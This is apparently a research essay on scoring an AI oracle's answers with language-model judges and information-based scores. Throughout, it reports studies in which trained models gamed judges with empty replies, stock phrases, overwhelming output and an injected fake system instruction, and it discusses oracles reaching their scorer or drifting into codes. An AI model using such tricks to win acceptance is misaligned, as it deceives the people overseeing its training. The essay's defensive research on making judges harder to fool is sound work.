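A judge that has a human answer only has to decide whether the oracle's answer means the same thing, rather than whether it is correct, which the judge may not know. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, compared the two tasks on difficult maths problems, where a program could check the verdicts. They used Scott's π to measure agreement between the judge and the program, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, reached 0.72 without the correct answer and 0.98 with it. A model with only 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97 with the correct answer.

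Judges without a reference answer err mostly by accepting wrong answers. On questions with answers in ordinary language, this accounted for more than 80% of the errors that two leading models made in the same study. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) concludes that such judges measure how plausible an answer is. When a judge had to commit to its own answer before giving a verdict, it accepted 1.2% of wrong answers instead of 71.9%. A human answer also gives the judge a fixed point of comparison that the oracle can't influence.

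Matching an answer to a reference can be harder than checking the answer directly. If a question asks for any network that contains a loop, finding the loop is simple, but deciding whether two large networks have the same structure can be hard. A reference also helps little when the judge has to compare quality. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, tested eight judges on long texts. A reference raised the judges' average accuracy from 54.9% to 81.7% when they decided whether a long response reached the right final answer, but only from 41.8% to 42.1% when they predicted which research report experts preferred. Operators should therefore ask the judge whether the oracle named the same cause as the person, and not which explanation is better.

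### How closely judges agree with people

To test judges on ordinary language, Chandak and colleagues had people grade answers to 493 questions from one test of knowledge and 126 from another. The best judges agreed with a human grader about as often as two human graders agreed with each other. However, they kept only questions that both graders thought had a single correct answer. This removed more than half of the questions, so answers from a panel will be messier than the ones they tested.

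Newer tests show similar agreement on short answers to questions about long material. In *DocScope* (2026), every judge agreed with human labels on more than 96% of 150 answers about long documents. *Rethinking RAG in Long Videos* (2026) found that a judge and a person agreed 95.8% of the time, while two people agreed 93.7% of the time. The 95.8% figure is probably too high, because the people saw the judge's verdict before deciding whether it was right.

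Chen and colleagues' figure of 81.7% is much lower. Their judge had to find the final answer in responses that averaged about 3,000 tokens. Without a reference, accuracy generally fell as responses got longer. Judges do better when they check one point at a time. In *Where Do Long Captions Fail?* (2026), three judges decided whether a long image caption supported, contradicted or omitted a given point. Their agreement with people (Cohen's κ) was 0.89 to 0.92, compared with 0.94 between people. Contradictions were the hardest to label.

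An agreement figure combines two kinds of error. A false acceptance is a verdict of "match" for answers that don't match, and a false rejection is a verdict of "no match" for answers that do. On the 500 maths problems where a rule-based program had accepted no wrong answers, Gupta and Joshi report that a language model accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the correct ones. Most model judges lean towards accepting, but one reward model accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

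Huang and colleagues tested judges on cases that a rule-based program had rejected, which tend to be difficult. A general model with 7 billion parameters missed 49% of the correct answers, and 16% of the answers it accepted were wrong. The best specially trained judge missed 14%, and 10% of the answers it accepted were wrong. A judge that agrees with people 97% of the time on easy material can therefore be much less reliable on difficult answers, where a judge is most needed.

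### What errors do to the best answer

An oracle trained against a judge learns to maximise the probability that the judge accepts its answer. Let q be the share of people whose answers really match the oracle's, a the false acceptance rate and r the false rejection rate. The probability of acceptance is

q(1 − r) + (1 − q)a = a + (1 − a − r)q.

If a and r are the same for every answer, this is a straight line in q. It slopes upwards if a + r is less than 1, so the answer that matches the most people still scores highest. The errors only shrink the differences between answers, multiplying them by J = 1 − a − r.

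The table shows the results for the bridge question under four judges. The first makes no errors. The second makes random errors, with a = 5% and r = 15%. The third is perfect except that half the time it fails to match "rust" with "corrosion". The fourth is perfect except that half the time it accepts a particular text that names no cause, whatever the person wrote.

| Oracle's answer | No errors | Random errors | Misses half the synonyms | Accepts empty text half the time |
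|---|---|---|---|---|
| "corrosion" | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| "flood damage" | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| "don't know" | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Text naming no cause | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.50 |

Random errors don't change the ranking, but they narrow the lead of "corrosion" from 5 points to 4. With the third judge, "flood damage" scores highest, even though the judge is wrong about "corrosion" in only 9% of episodes. "Flood damage" would score highest whenever this judge missed more than 28% of the synonyms. With the fourth judge, the highest-scoring answer contains no information.

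The last case is worst on questions that divide people. The empty text scores higher than the best honest answer because that answer is accepted only 40% of the time. If 95% of the panel gave the same answer, an honest oracle would score 0.95 and the empty text would still score 0.50.

When an oracle also states its confidence, random judge errors bias that figure, but operators who know the error rates can correct it. The oracle would learn to state 37% for "corrosion", because the judge accepts that answer 37% of the time. Subtracting a and dividing by J gives (0.37 − 0.05)/0.80, or 40%.

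Random errors also leave the oracle's best strategy under the two-sample score unchanged if they are equally common in all three comparisons. Each comparison then averages a plus J times its true value, so the whole score averages a plus J times its value without errors. In practice, a judge will make fewer errors when it compares the oracle's samples with each other, because they are often word for word the same. If it made none there, the oracle would do best to answer "corrosion" 39% of the time, "flood damage" 35% and "don't know" 27%, which is slightly more even than the true shares.

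Experiments on random errors in training broadly agree with the formula. Gupta and Joshi describe a model that learned maths while the program reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, which makes J equal to 0.2. Its accuracy rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without the errors. When the program reversed half the rewards, J was zero and the model learned nothing. There are exceptions. Another model collapsed at 30%, and in a set of coding experiments, false acceptances did more damage than false rejections at the same J.

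J gives little information about errors that depend on the answer. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) planted different kinds of errors in an otherwise accurate checker and found that the overall error rate and J predicted training outcomes poorly. In one run, the checker wrongly accepted any answer that contained a certain word, and the model's accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. A similar error that occurred only half the time did no such harm, because the model gained too little from it to learn to exploit it.

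Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, show that a few wrong rejections that follow a pattern can change what a model says. They trained language models to answer factual questions, with one point for an accepted answer and half a point for "I don't know". Their judges had no reference answer. In one set of 750 training questions, the model correctly named the capitals of twelve former states, and a strict judge rejected eleven of these answers. After training, the model answered "I don't know" for 98% of the other former-state capitals it had known before, such as Yugoslavia's, although none of these had appeared in training. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", the model gave the right capital for 94% of those it had refused.

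When random rejections made a model abstain just as often overall, it refused only 50% of these capitals. To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance used a more lenient grader and changed only its verdicts on the twelve training answers. Refusals rose from 5% when all twelve were accepted to 90% when all twelve were rejected. Judges that saw the reference answer caused no such refusals, so there is good reason to expect less trouble when the judge has a human answer.

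Even with a reference, a judge can reject correct answers. On another set of questions, a string-matching program with an incomplete answer key rejected more than a third of the correct answers, and several models ended up answering "I don't know" to everything. An oracle could do the same, since "don't know" earns 0.25 points on the bridge question. If the judge wrongly rejected more than 37.5% of matching answers that named a cause, "don't know" would become the best answer.

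### Giving the oracle a reader again

The scheme seals the oracle's answers so that they can't sway a grader, but a model judge has to read them. Words that flatter the judge, assert that the answer is correct or give instructions can affect its verdict. An oracle can therefore gain by adding such words, which it can't do under exact match.

A judge is still a safer reader than a person in one respect. If the software lets the judge return only a verdict, it can give the wrong reward, but it can't let the oracle out of its box or act on its advice. However, the oracle writes one answer before the random draw, so any text it has learned to add to sway the judge also appears in the episodes where people read the answer. Text that sways a language model trained on human writing may also sway some people.

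High agreement with people doesn't show that a judge is hard to fool, because the usual tests use answers that nobody wrote to fool it. Chandak and colleagues say they did not test their matching judges against deliberate gaming. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, found that, of the scores they compared, model judges tracked human ratings best but could be manipulated.

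Not every judge shows every suspected bias. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), six judges marked answers against fixed criteria. Longer answers to the same question scored higher, but apparently because they covered more of the criteria. One family of writers wrote answers more than twice as long as another's, but their average scores were almost identical, at 0.868 and 0.875. Giving the judge specific points to check seems to reduce the effect of padding.

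### Models that learned to win acceptance

Several research groups have trained models against judges that had the correct answer, and some of the models learned to get their responses accepted without giving that answer.

Huang and colleagues trained a small judge to compare maths answers, and the training made it more accurate on a fixed test. It found 62% of the correct answers that a rule-based program had missed, up from 49%, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were correct. They then used it as a backup to the rule-based program while training another model. After about 450 training steps, the reward rose sharply, but GPT-4o's checks of the same kind of answers showed no such improvement and later showed a steep decline. The model had learned to get the judge to accept replies with no mathematical content. This problem didn't appear when they trained a model with the original,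 less accurate judge, although that judge accepted many such replies when they tested it directly. They suspect that the model in training wasn't capable enough to find them.

Gupta and Joshi's survey includes similar failures. With one judge, 94% of a model's replies ended up as a stock opening with no answer. With another, five of ten training runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly into empty replies. Outside maths, *Gaia2* (2026) describes an AI agent that learned to fill its output with increasingly complicated material, which overwhelmed the judge and led it to accept wrong results.

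Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, asked which of a judge's flaws a model will exploit first. They measured how often the model produced each of 14 kinds of empty reply before training, and how often the judge accepted each kind. Multiplying the two gives the rate at which the model would be rewarded for that kind of reply. For example, a reply that the model writes 2% of the time and the judge accepts 50% of the time would be rewarded more often than one written 1% of the time and accepted 90% of the time.

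In all 12 of the main runs where a model exploited the judge, the kind of reply with the highest product came first. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified that kind of reply in only six. The judge's accuracy was also a poor guide to whether it would be exploited. Of two judges tested on the same starting models, the one with 97.9% accuracy was exploited in all three runs, and the one with 93.3% accuracy was exploited in one.

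All of the exploitation happened on hard problems, where the model rarely earned a reward honestly. This fits the bridge example, in which an empty reply becomes attractive when no honest answer is accepted often. An oracle faces similar conditions when its panel disagrees.

A large qualification to this result is that Lyu and colleagues planted the habit. Their small model almost never wrote empty replies on its own, so they added such replies to its earlier training. Without them, no exploitation appeared in 300 training steps. Planted replies made up about a quarter of the examples in the main runs, but 3% to 3.8% was enough in six further runs. A more capable oracle might find a judge's flaws by itself, including ones that nobody has listed.

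### What the defences achieved

The easiest defence is a short answer field. In the forecasting project by Chandak and colleagues, answers were usually one to three words long. The judge used in training and the one used for testing gave the same verdict about 97% of the time, and a manual check found at least 95% of the verdicts accurate. A short field leaves no room for a long argument, but some of the replies that fooled other judges contained no answer and were only a few characters long. The program should therefore also check that the field contains an answer of the right kind.

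Extracting the final answer keeps the rest of the reply from the judge. In Lyu and colleagues' runs, a program sent the judge only the final answer if the model had marked one, and otherwise the last 1,000 characters of the reply. None of the planted replies had a marked answer, so all of them reached the judge. Giving zero to any reply without a marked answer would have stopped them, but the model might then have learned to put the same text in the answer field.

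Simple code should extract the answer from the oracle's reply, because a language model used for this step is another model that the reply could mislead. Code can also make mistakes. Gupta and Joshi note that the choice of extraction method alone can change scores on a maths test by up to 10 points. *Not One Belief* (2026) points out that a program that only checks whether a reply contains the correct name will accept a reply that rejects that name. Requiring the oracle to put its answer in a separate field removes the need for extraction.

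A panel of judges helps less than its size suggests, because language models tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges together gave about as much information as two independent votes. Under the variance formula for human panels, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44 between judges. In Yue and Vance's experiments, a majority vote of five judges rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers about former states, and the models trained on it refused 85% and 95% of such capitals. Operators could require every judge to accept, but this would also increase false rejections.

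**Retrained judges.** Training a judge on the texts that have fooled it works better. In one project in Gupta and Joshi's survey, this reduced the average number of false acceptances per training run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judges. But a new search still found texts that the retrained judges accepted between 9% and 31% of the time. Blocking one flaw at a time may help even less. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the first kind of reply that a model had exploited, the model began exploiting another kind only 10 to 20 training steps later than it had exploited the first.

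The design of the judge seems to matter more. In Huang and colleagues' tests, judges that wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict were much easier to fool than judges trained to give a verdict directly, possibly because a misleading answer can steer the reasoning. When they trained a model against a direct judge with 3 billion parameters, the judge's reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout, with no late collapse. This is the most encouraging result here, but it comes from one training run on maths problems with short answers.

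Larger judges are usually harder to fool, but there are exceptions. A general model with 72 billion parameters accepted 1.2% of Huang and colleagues' misleading replies on average, while a version specialised for maths accepted 12.0%. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found that more accurate judges, and larger judges within the same model family, were gamed less deeply, though the judges in that study had no reference answer.

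An extra check can also fix a specific weakness in the judge. *Gaia2* added a general check on the style of the output, and the agent stopped exploiting the judge.

**Human audits.** People can catch errors that the judge misses, but in this scheme they must not read the oracle's answer in a scored episode. They can instead audit unscored episodes, where the oracle's reward is always zero. The operators collect an independent human answer and run the judge, and an auditor then checks the verdict against the two answers. The oracle can't tell the two kinds of episode apart when it writes, so the judge's error rate should be the same in both. If auditors could change the reward, the oracle would again have a reason to persuade them.

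Operators should decide in advance what error rate they will tolerate. *Not One Belief* set a standard for its judge before using it, and kept string matching as its main scorer when the judge fell short. If 300 randomly chosen acceptances contain no mistakes, operators can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of acceptances are wrong. They should also count false rejections separately for each kind of question, as Yue and Vance recommend, because neither accuracy nor the overall rate of "don't know" revealed the lost capitals.

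Audits have to continue throughout training because the oracle's answers change as it learns. Finding a flaw is easier than removing its effects. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with planted errors in which the researchers replaced the faulty checker with a perfect one at regular intervals. They had to do this at every second training step to prevent a collapse, and the model still kept producing the text that fooled the faulty checker.

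## Scores built from separate claims and shared information

An oracle can raise its score with any text that a model judge wrongly accepts, and no theorem limits by how much. Researchers have tried two ways to provide such a limit while still scoring ordinary prose. One turns each text into a list of separate points and applies a proper scoring rule to them. The other estimates how much information the oracle's answer shares with the human answer.

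### Reading an answer point by point

Wu and Hartline (2024), in *ElicitationGPT*, studied university courses in which students review each other's homework and the instructor reviews some of it too. The instructor's review corresponds to the human answer, and a student's review to the oracle's answer. The method needs a group of similar items, such as all the submissions for one assignment:

1. A language model summarises the instructor's reviews into a list of points, such as "the base case is correct".
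2. For each review, the model reads off whether the instructor agrees with each point, disagrees or doesn't mention it.
3. A program counts how often the instructor agrees with each point. Someone who hadn't looked at the submission could do no better than expect this share.
4. The model reads off the student's position on each point in the same way.
5. A proper scoring rule compares the student's positions with the instructor's, and the program combines the results, for example by averaging them.

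For the bridge, the group could be questions about many different closures. Suppose 20% of all the human answers in the group blame corrosion, and count everyone else as disagreeing. One of the rules that Wu and Hartline use, the V-shaped score, then gives:

| Oracle's position on corrosion | Person agrees | Person disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees | 1 | 0.375 |
| Disagrees | 0 | 0.625 |
| Doesn't mention it | 0.5 | 0.5 |

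The 2024 paper mistakenly swaps the scores for the two kinds of mistake, which would reward disagreeing with everything. An oracle that knows nothing about this bridge averages 0.5 whatever it writes. One that knows more should agree if it thinks the person is more than 20% likely to blame corrosion, and disagree if it thinks the chance is lower.

### What the guarantee assumes

Wu and Hartline prove that honest reporting is optimal if the model reads every text perfectly and if, on each point, the forecaster knows either the truth or only the group's percentages.

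An oracle that faces a divided panel doesn't fit the second assumption. It expects 40% of people to blame corrosion and 35% to blame flood damage. If flood damage also has a 20% share in the group, agreeing with the corrosion point averages 0.63 and agreeing with the flood point averages 0.59. Both averages are higher than the score for silence, so the oracle scores best by blaming both causes, although nobody on the panel does. Letting the oracle state a probability for each point, and applying the Brier score to those probabilities, would fix this.

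The assumption about the reader matters just as much. For readers that make mistakes, Wu and Hartline prove the weaker result that a forecaster who hasn't looked at the item can't beat "I don't know" on average, even with text designed to fool the reader. This is because a stock phrase that tricks the model into reading agreement with every point produces the same reading for every item in the group, and any fixed set of positions averages at most 0.5. The result is useful because many of the empty replies that fooled model judges were stock phrases of this kind. But the proof doesn't cover an oracle that has read the question and adapts its tricks to it.

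Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) write in *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* that honesty stays optimal for informed forecasters if the model reading their text misreads the position of any given text less than half the time. That limit seems too high. Suppose the oracle is sure that the person will blame corrosion, and the model is wrong 40% of the time. When the model is wrong, it reads a plain "corrosion" as disagreement and an evasive text as agreement. The plain answer averages 0.60, while the evasive one averages 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.70. Under the V-shaped score, the error rate has to be below one third for the plain answer to score higher. This has to hold for every text the oracle could write, including text it has learned to write because the model misreads it.

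Operators can make the reader harder to exploit by showing it only the oracle's answer and the list of points, so that it has no human answer to copy from. (Wu and Hartline's program let the reader see the earlier conversation about the instructor's reviews.) The list also comes from human texts, so it leaves out any claim that no person made. The oracle could therefore add false or threatening statements without lowering its score.

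### How well the points track human marks

Wu and Hartline tested the method on 628 student reviews from three courses. They ranked the students by average score and compared these rankings with those based on the instructor's marks for the same reviews and on overall course grades. The table shows rank correlations for GPT-4 used as an ordinary judge and for the most consistent of four versions of the method, which scores only the two topics with the most points.

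| Course | Points and instructor's marks | Judge and instructor's marks | Points and course grades | Judge and course grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms 1 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Algorithms 2 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| Mechanism design | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.43 |

The instructor's own marks correlated with course grades at only 0.47 to 0.55, so the points may be the less noisy measure, although each course had just 12 to 24 students. The method also needs a capable model as the reader. When GPT-3.5 replaced GPT-4, the correlations with the instructor's marks in the two algorithms courses fell from 0.65 to 0.18 and 0.11, mostly because GPT-3.5 summarised badly.

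The judge was easy to manipulate. When Wu and Hartline added to each review a fake system instruction asking for a slightly higher mark, scores rose by 0.10 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the judge's prompt included a warning about such tricks. They rely on the theorem for their own score.

Some proper scores match human marks much better than others. Lu and colleagues fitted a separate proper rule for each point so that the total came as close as possible to the instructor's marks. On individual reviews from the two algorithms courses, the fitted score had a correlation of 0.717 with those marks, compared with 0.294 for the plain average of V-shaped scores. In one assignment, the fitted rules gave the most weight to points about correctness and almost none to points about clarity. With only about 23 reviews per assignment and six numbers to fit for every point, a score like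 this could easily overfit. Still, operators could use the method to decide which points matter while keeping the score proper.

### Mutual information and its bound

The second approach needs no list of points. Let X be the oracle's answer and Y the human answer to the same question, both of which vary from question to question. Their *mutual information* is

I(X; Y) = Σ P(x, y) ln [P(x, y) / (P(x)P(y))],

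where the sum runs over all pairs of answers. It is zero if the two answers are unrelated, and it grows as one becomes a better guide to the other. A second version measures the same dependence by total variation, which adds up plain differences:

I_TV(X; Y) = ½ Σ |P(x, y) − P(x)P(y)|.

Suppose people answer yes to half of a set of yes/no questions, and the oracle matches 90% of their yes answers and 90% of their no answers. The first measure is then 0.37 out of a possible 0.69, and the second is 0.40 out of a possible 0.50.

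What makes these measures attractive is the *data-processing inequality*. If σ is any way of rewriting the oracle's answer that uses no further information about the human answer, then

I(σ(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y).

Padding, flattery and a confident tone are all rewritings of this kind, so they can't raise the true mutual information. Nobody can calculate it for free text, though, because there are too many possible texts, so a program has to estimate it. Xu and colleagues, whose 2026 comparison found model judges open to manipulation, work out what survives. Suppose the average score S is within ε of the true value for the original answers and for every rewritten version. Then

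S(rewritten) ≤ I(rewritten) + ε ≤ I(original) + ε ≤ S(original) + 2ε.

Rewriting can therefore gain at most 2ε. In the yes/no example under total variation, an ε of 0.05 could let an oracle that matches people 90% of the time score as well as one that always matches them. And ε has to cover text written to fool the estimator, where errors are likely to be largest. Xu and colleagues call this a strong condition and treat experiments as essential.

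The inequality also implies that an oracle's answer can't carry more information about the human answer than the question does, because the oracle writes it from the question, with some randomness, and without seeing the human answer. By this measure, copying the question would score as well as any answer. Mutual information assumes an ideal reader, who would already know from the question how people respond to it. Real estimators fall short of this, so a good answer still improves their predictions. But operators should make sure that the oracle gets no credit for repeating the question.

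### GEM: how much the answer helps a model predict

Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, estimate mutual information with a language model's token probabilities. Their score, GEM, is

ln P(y | x) − ln P(y).

The model calculates the probability of the human text y twice, once with the other answer x in its prompt and once without x. The difference shows how much x helped the model predict y.

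The oracle can't affect the second term. The first is the logarithmic score from earlier, except that the probabilities come from a model that has read the oracle's answer. On the bridge question, the best answer is the text that brings the model's predictions closest to the answer distribution, such as a sentence that gives all four percentages. If the model then predicted exactly these percentages, the first term would average −1.36, counting each cause as a single fixed string. If the oracle wrote only "flood damage" and the model then gave that answer 97% and the others 1% each, the average would be −3.00. GEM can therefore reward an honest account of disagreement without needing a list of options. However, the text that produces the best predictions from the model may not be the clearest to a person.

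In any likelihood score, wording can outweigh content. To prevent this, GEM first uses another language model to summarise both texts in a standard style. A variant, GEM-S, also includes a synopsis of the task in both prompts, so that repeating the synopsis doesn't raise the score. For an oracle, the question could replace the synopsis.

In the original tests, on reviews of student project proposals, the rank correlation with an instructor's grades was 0.54 for GPT-4o as a judge, 0.48 for GEM-S, 0.43 for GEM, and 0.30 for GEM without the summarising step. On conference reviews, the judge's scores rose significantly when the researchers rephrased the reviews or added meaningless sentences, while GEM's did not. The judge also gave fictitious reviews based only on a paper's abstract scores 0.7 standard deviations higher than the real ones, while GEM-S gave them scores almost 0.6 standard deviations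 lower.

GEM needs token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide. *PromptNCE* (2026) tries to get the estimates by prompting instead. GEM also needs human texts that contain original human information. If every reviewer had used GPT-4o, GEM might unfairly rank GPT-4o first, so a panel that pastes in chatbot replies would make GEM's scores unreliable too.

### Contrasting the right human text with a wrong one

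Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, estimate the total-variation version with yes/no questions. They ask a language model, which they call the critic, whether two texts come from the same source. The score, TVD-MI, is the share of same-source pairs for which the critic answers yes, minus the share of pairs about different items for which it answers yes.

The score would equal the true total-variation information if the critic were perfect, and any other critic gives a lower score. *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation* (2025) notes that total variation is the only measure in its family for which a yes/no critic is enough.

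Subtracting the acceptance rate on mismatched pairs blocks a trick that worked on ordinary judges. One judge described earlier accepted a certain empty text half the time, whatever the person had written. A critic that did the same would accept the text equally often against matched and mismatched answers, so the text would score 0.50 − 0.50 = 0.

Robertson and Koyejo tested the TVD-MI score on ten kinds of translation, summary and review. In nine of them, it ranked a pair of faithful texts above a pair with one unfaithful text 70% to 77% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For conference reviews, the figure was 54%. On one set of summaries, they then altered the surface of the texts, for example by changing letter case or inserting short codes. TVD-MI still ranked the pairs correctly 71% to 76% of the time, while the same model used as a judge with a reference was right 54% to 67%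 of the time. The changes also raised the average TVD-MI score by 0.03 to 0.11, although an exact measure would not have risen. They add that their guarantee can fail if an answer contains unhelpful material chosen to overlap with the other text.

The question the critic answers is too easy for scoring an oracle. The answer "The bridge closed because of a problem with the bridge" could earn a perfect score because it clearly concerns the same closure as the matched human answer.

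Xu and colleagues make the task harder by splitting the human text into separate statements. The critic decides whether the candidate's answer supports each one, and the program does the same with human texts about other items:

S = share of matched statements supported − share of unrelated statements supported.

If an answer supports two of the three statements in the matched text and none in the unrelated one, it scores 0.67. Generic remarks support both texts about equally, so they mostly cancel out. Operators could take the unrelated texts from human answers they have already collected, ideally to similar questions, so that an answer can't score well just by naming the right topic.

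### Seven datasets, three kinds of test

Xu and colleagues compared these scores with model judges and older similarity measures on seven datasets of 50 to 800 texts. Three datasets contain peer reviews, two contain summaries and two contain long answers to questions. Each information score combines one of two measures, one of two estimation methods and one of three ways of reading the text. The researchers tried all 12 combinations and used the best one for each way of reading in the later tests.

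The first test was correlation with human ratings, which four of the datasets include:

| Score | Homework reviews | Project reviews | Summaries | Medical answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEM | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| TVD-MI | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Statement-level | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Judge: Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Judge: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
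| Judge: GPT-5-mini | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| Judge: GPT-4o-mini | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| ROUGE | −0.24 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| BLEU | −0.33 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| BERTScore | −0.13 | −0.06 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

A judge came first on every dataset. On this evidence alone, an operator would choose one.

In the second test, the researchers damaged the texts in six ways, and a score passed if it fell significantly. They replaced the text with one about another item, deleted every other sentence, had a model fill the gaps left by such deletions, cut the text to about a tenth of its length, reversed its verdict, or had a model write a new text from limited material, such as an abstract, a headline and opening paragraph, or the question. In the third test, they tried to raise the score without adding information, by rephrasing the text, adding empty filler, or making its opinions more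 positive, negative, hedged or extreme. A score failed this test if it rose significantly.

| Score | Failed damage tests (of 37) | Failed manipulation tests (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| GEM | 5 | 7 |
| TVD-MI | 15 | 0 |
| Statement-level | 3 | 0 |
| Judge: Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 20 |
| Judge: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 18 |
| Judge: GPT-5-mini | 5 | 19 |
| Judge: GPT-4o-mini | 10 | 26 |

The critic in the TVD-MI and statement-level scores was also Claude Haiku 4.5. The same model failed 20 manipulation tests as a judge and none as a critic, so the difference must come from the design of the score.

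A score that gave every text the same number would pass all 30 manipulation tests and fail all 37 damage tests, so passing the manipulation tests isn't enough to show that a score is useful. TVD-MI passed every manipulation test but failed 15 of the damage tests, so it may have passed partly because it is insensitive to changes in the text. Insensitivity doesn't explain the statement-level score's results, because that score detected nearly all the damage. Its margins of error were mostly 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations, so the manipulation tests could have missed only small increases in the score.

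All three failures of the statement-level score involved texts written only from a headline and opening paragraph, or only from a question. The score didn't change significantly for these texts. The judges often preferred them to the originals, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated them 1.2 standard deviations higher on the medical questions. Some of the medical replacements may have been good answers, since a capable model can answer many medical questions without further material.

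GEM did worse than in its original tests, and five of its seven failures were on conference reviews. Xu and colleagues suspect that their new rephrasing prompt made reviews easier to match because it let the model reorganise them as well as polish them. The effect was small, at 0.07 standard deviations, compared with 0.25 when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the judge.

### When every yes becomes a no

Mutual information measures how well one answer predicts another, so someone who lies consistently can score as well as someone honest. If the oracle in the yes/no example reversed all its answers, it would match people 10% of the time instead of 90%. Anyone who knew about the reversal could undo it, so the mutual information would still be 0.37, and the total-variation version would still be 0.40. Any other consistent code would also leave both scores unchanged, such as writing "rust" for flood damage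 and "flood damage" for rust.

The data-processing inequality implies that no strategy can beat honest reporting, but other strategies may tie with it. Robertson and Koyejo state that honest reporting is the unique best strategy under some measures, but consistently swapping the answers is a counterexample because it scores equally well.

Yet some of the scores did fall when Xu and colleagues reversed the verdicts of peer reviews, for instance from accept to reject, while keeping the structure and vocabulary. On the homework reviews, the statement-level score fell by 0.84 standard deviations, GEM by 0.39 and TVD-MI by 0.21. The statement-level score and GEM also fell significantly on the other two sets of reviews, but TVD-MI did not.

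If a flip only relabels the verdict, the true mutual information doesn't change, so these falls come from how each program compares the texts. The statement-level critic checks whether an answer *supports* a statement, and an answer with a reversed verdict doesn't. The TVD-MI critic checks whether two texts describe the same item, and a review that recommends rejection still describes the same paper. By that standard, "flood damage never closed the bridge" would match "flood damage closed the bridge".

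*Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (Robertson, 2026) shows that this protection depends on keeping the critic fixed. For example, two reporters see the same fair coin, and the critic counts equal reports as a match. Their score is 1 plus half the difference between their match rate on the same coin and their match rate on unrelated coins. If both are honest, they score 1 + ½(1 − ½) = 1.25. If one reporter reverses every report, the score falls to 1 + ½(0 − ½) = 0.75. But if the operators then choose the critic that gives the actual reports the highest score, it will count *unequal* reports as a match, and the score returns to 1.25.

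It's safer to train the critic on pairs that people have labelled by meaning than to train it to tell matched pairs of oracle and human answers from mismatched ones. The second method can improve the critic and so tighten the estimate, but if the oracle had drifted into a code, it would also teach the critic that code, and the reward would no longer be higher for plain language than for code. It's also safer to include plenty of reversed answers in every audit.

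### What an optimiser might find

Xu and colleagues chose their manipulations in advance, and no model searched for text that would raise the scores. They note that a model trained against a score may find strategies that a fixed set of tests doesn't include, and they recommend testing with an adaptive adversary. The absence of failures in 30 tests of the statement-level score is therefore weak evidence that it would hold up over thousands of training steps.

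The oracle can raise its score by naming several causes at once, because the critic checks only whether the oracle's answer supports the human's statements. The same is true of any one-way match. Suppose each person names a single cause, and the unrelated texts come from other bridge closures, where 20% of people blame flood damage and 20% blame corrosion or rust. "Corrosion" then scores 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20 on average, while "flood damage and corrosion" scores 0.75 − 0.40 = 0.35.

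The V-shaped score had the same fault. Both scores reward the oracle for asserting every claim that is more common among answers to this question than among answers to similar ones, even if the claims contradict each other. None of the six manipulations added a rival claim. Operators could also split the oracle's answer into statements and deduct points for those that the human answer doesn't support. That would reduce the reward for listing causes, but the data-processing argument and the test results above would not automatically apply to the new score.

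## When the oracle cannot match people or can reach the scorer

Every proof that honest reporting scores best assumes that the oracle can produce the best-scoring answer and that it can raise its score only by choosing what to write. If the oracle can't write what people write, the highest-scoring answer it can produce may be useless. A capable oracle might also find a way to alter the scorer, which is a program on a physical machine.

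### A robot that scores best by failing

In *Against mimicry*, another post on Arbital, Christiano imagines a person training a robot to stack blocks by imitation. The person stacks the blocks in about 3 seconds on 95% of attempts, and on the other 5% the pile collapses after the second block. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail almost exactly as the person does.

The robot is useful when it stacks the blocks slowly, which the person never does. Suppose the robot fails on a share f of attempts and stacks slowly on the rest. Under exact match, it scores only when both it and the person fail, so its average score is 0.05f, which is highest when the robot fails every time.

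The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures what misreporting costs under the logarithmic score, has two directions. The forward direction averages over what the person does:

KL(person ‖ robot) = 0.95 ln(0.95/0) + 0.05 ln(0.05/f).

The first term is infinite because the robot never stacks quickly, so forward KL can't rank the robot's options. If the robot stacked quickly by luck once in a thousand attempts, the first term would be finite and fixed, and the second term would be smallest if the robot failed on all the other attempts.

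The reverse direction averages over what the robot does:

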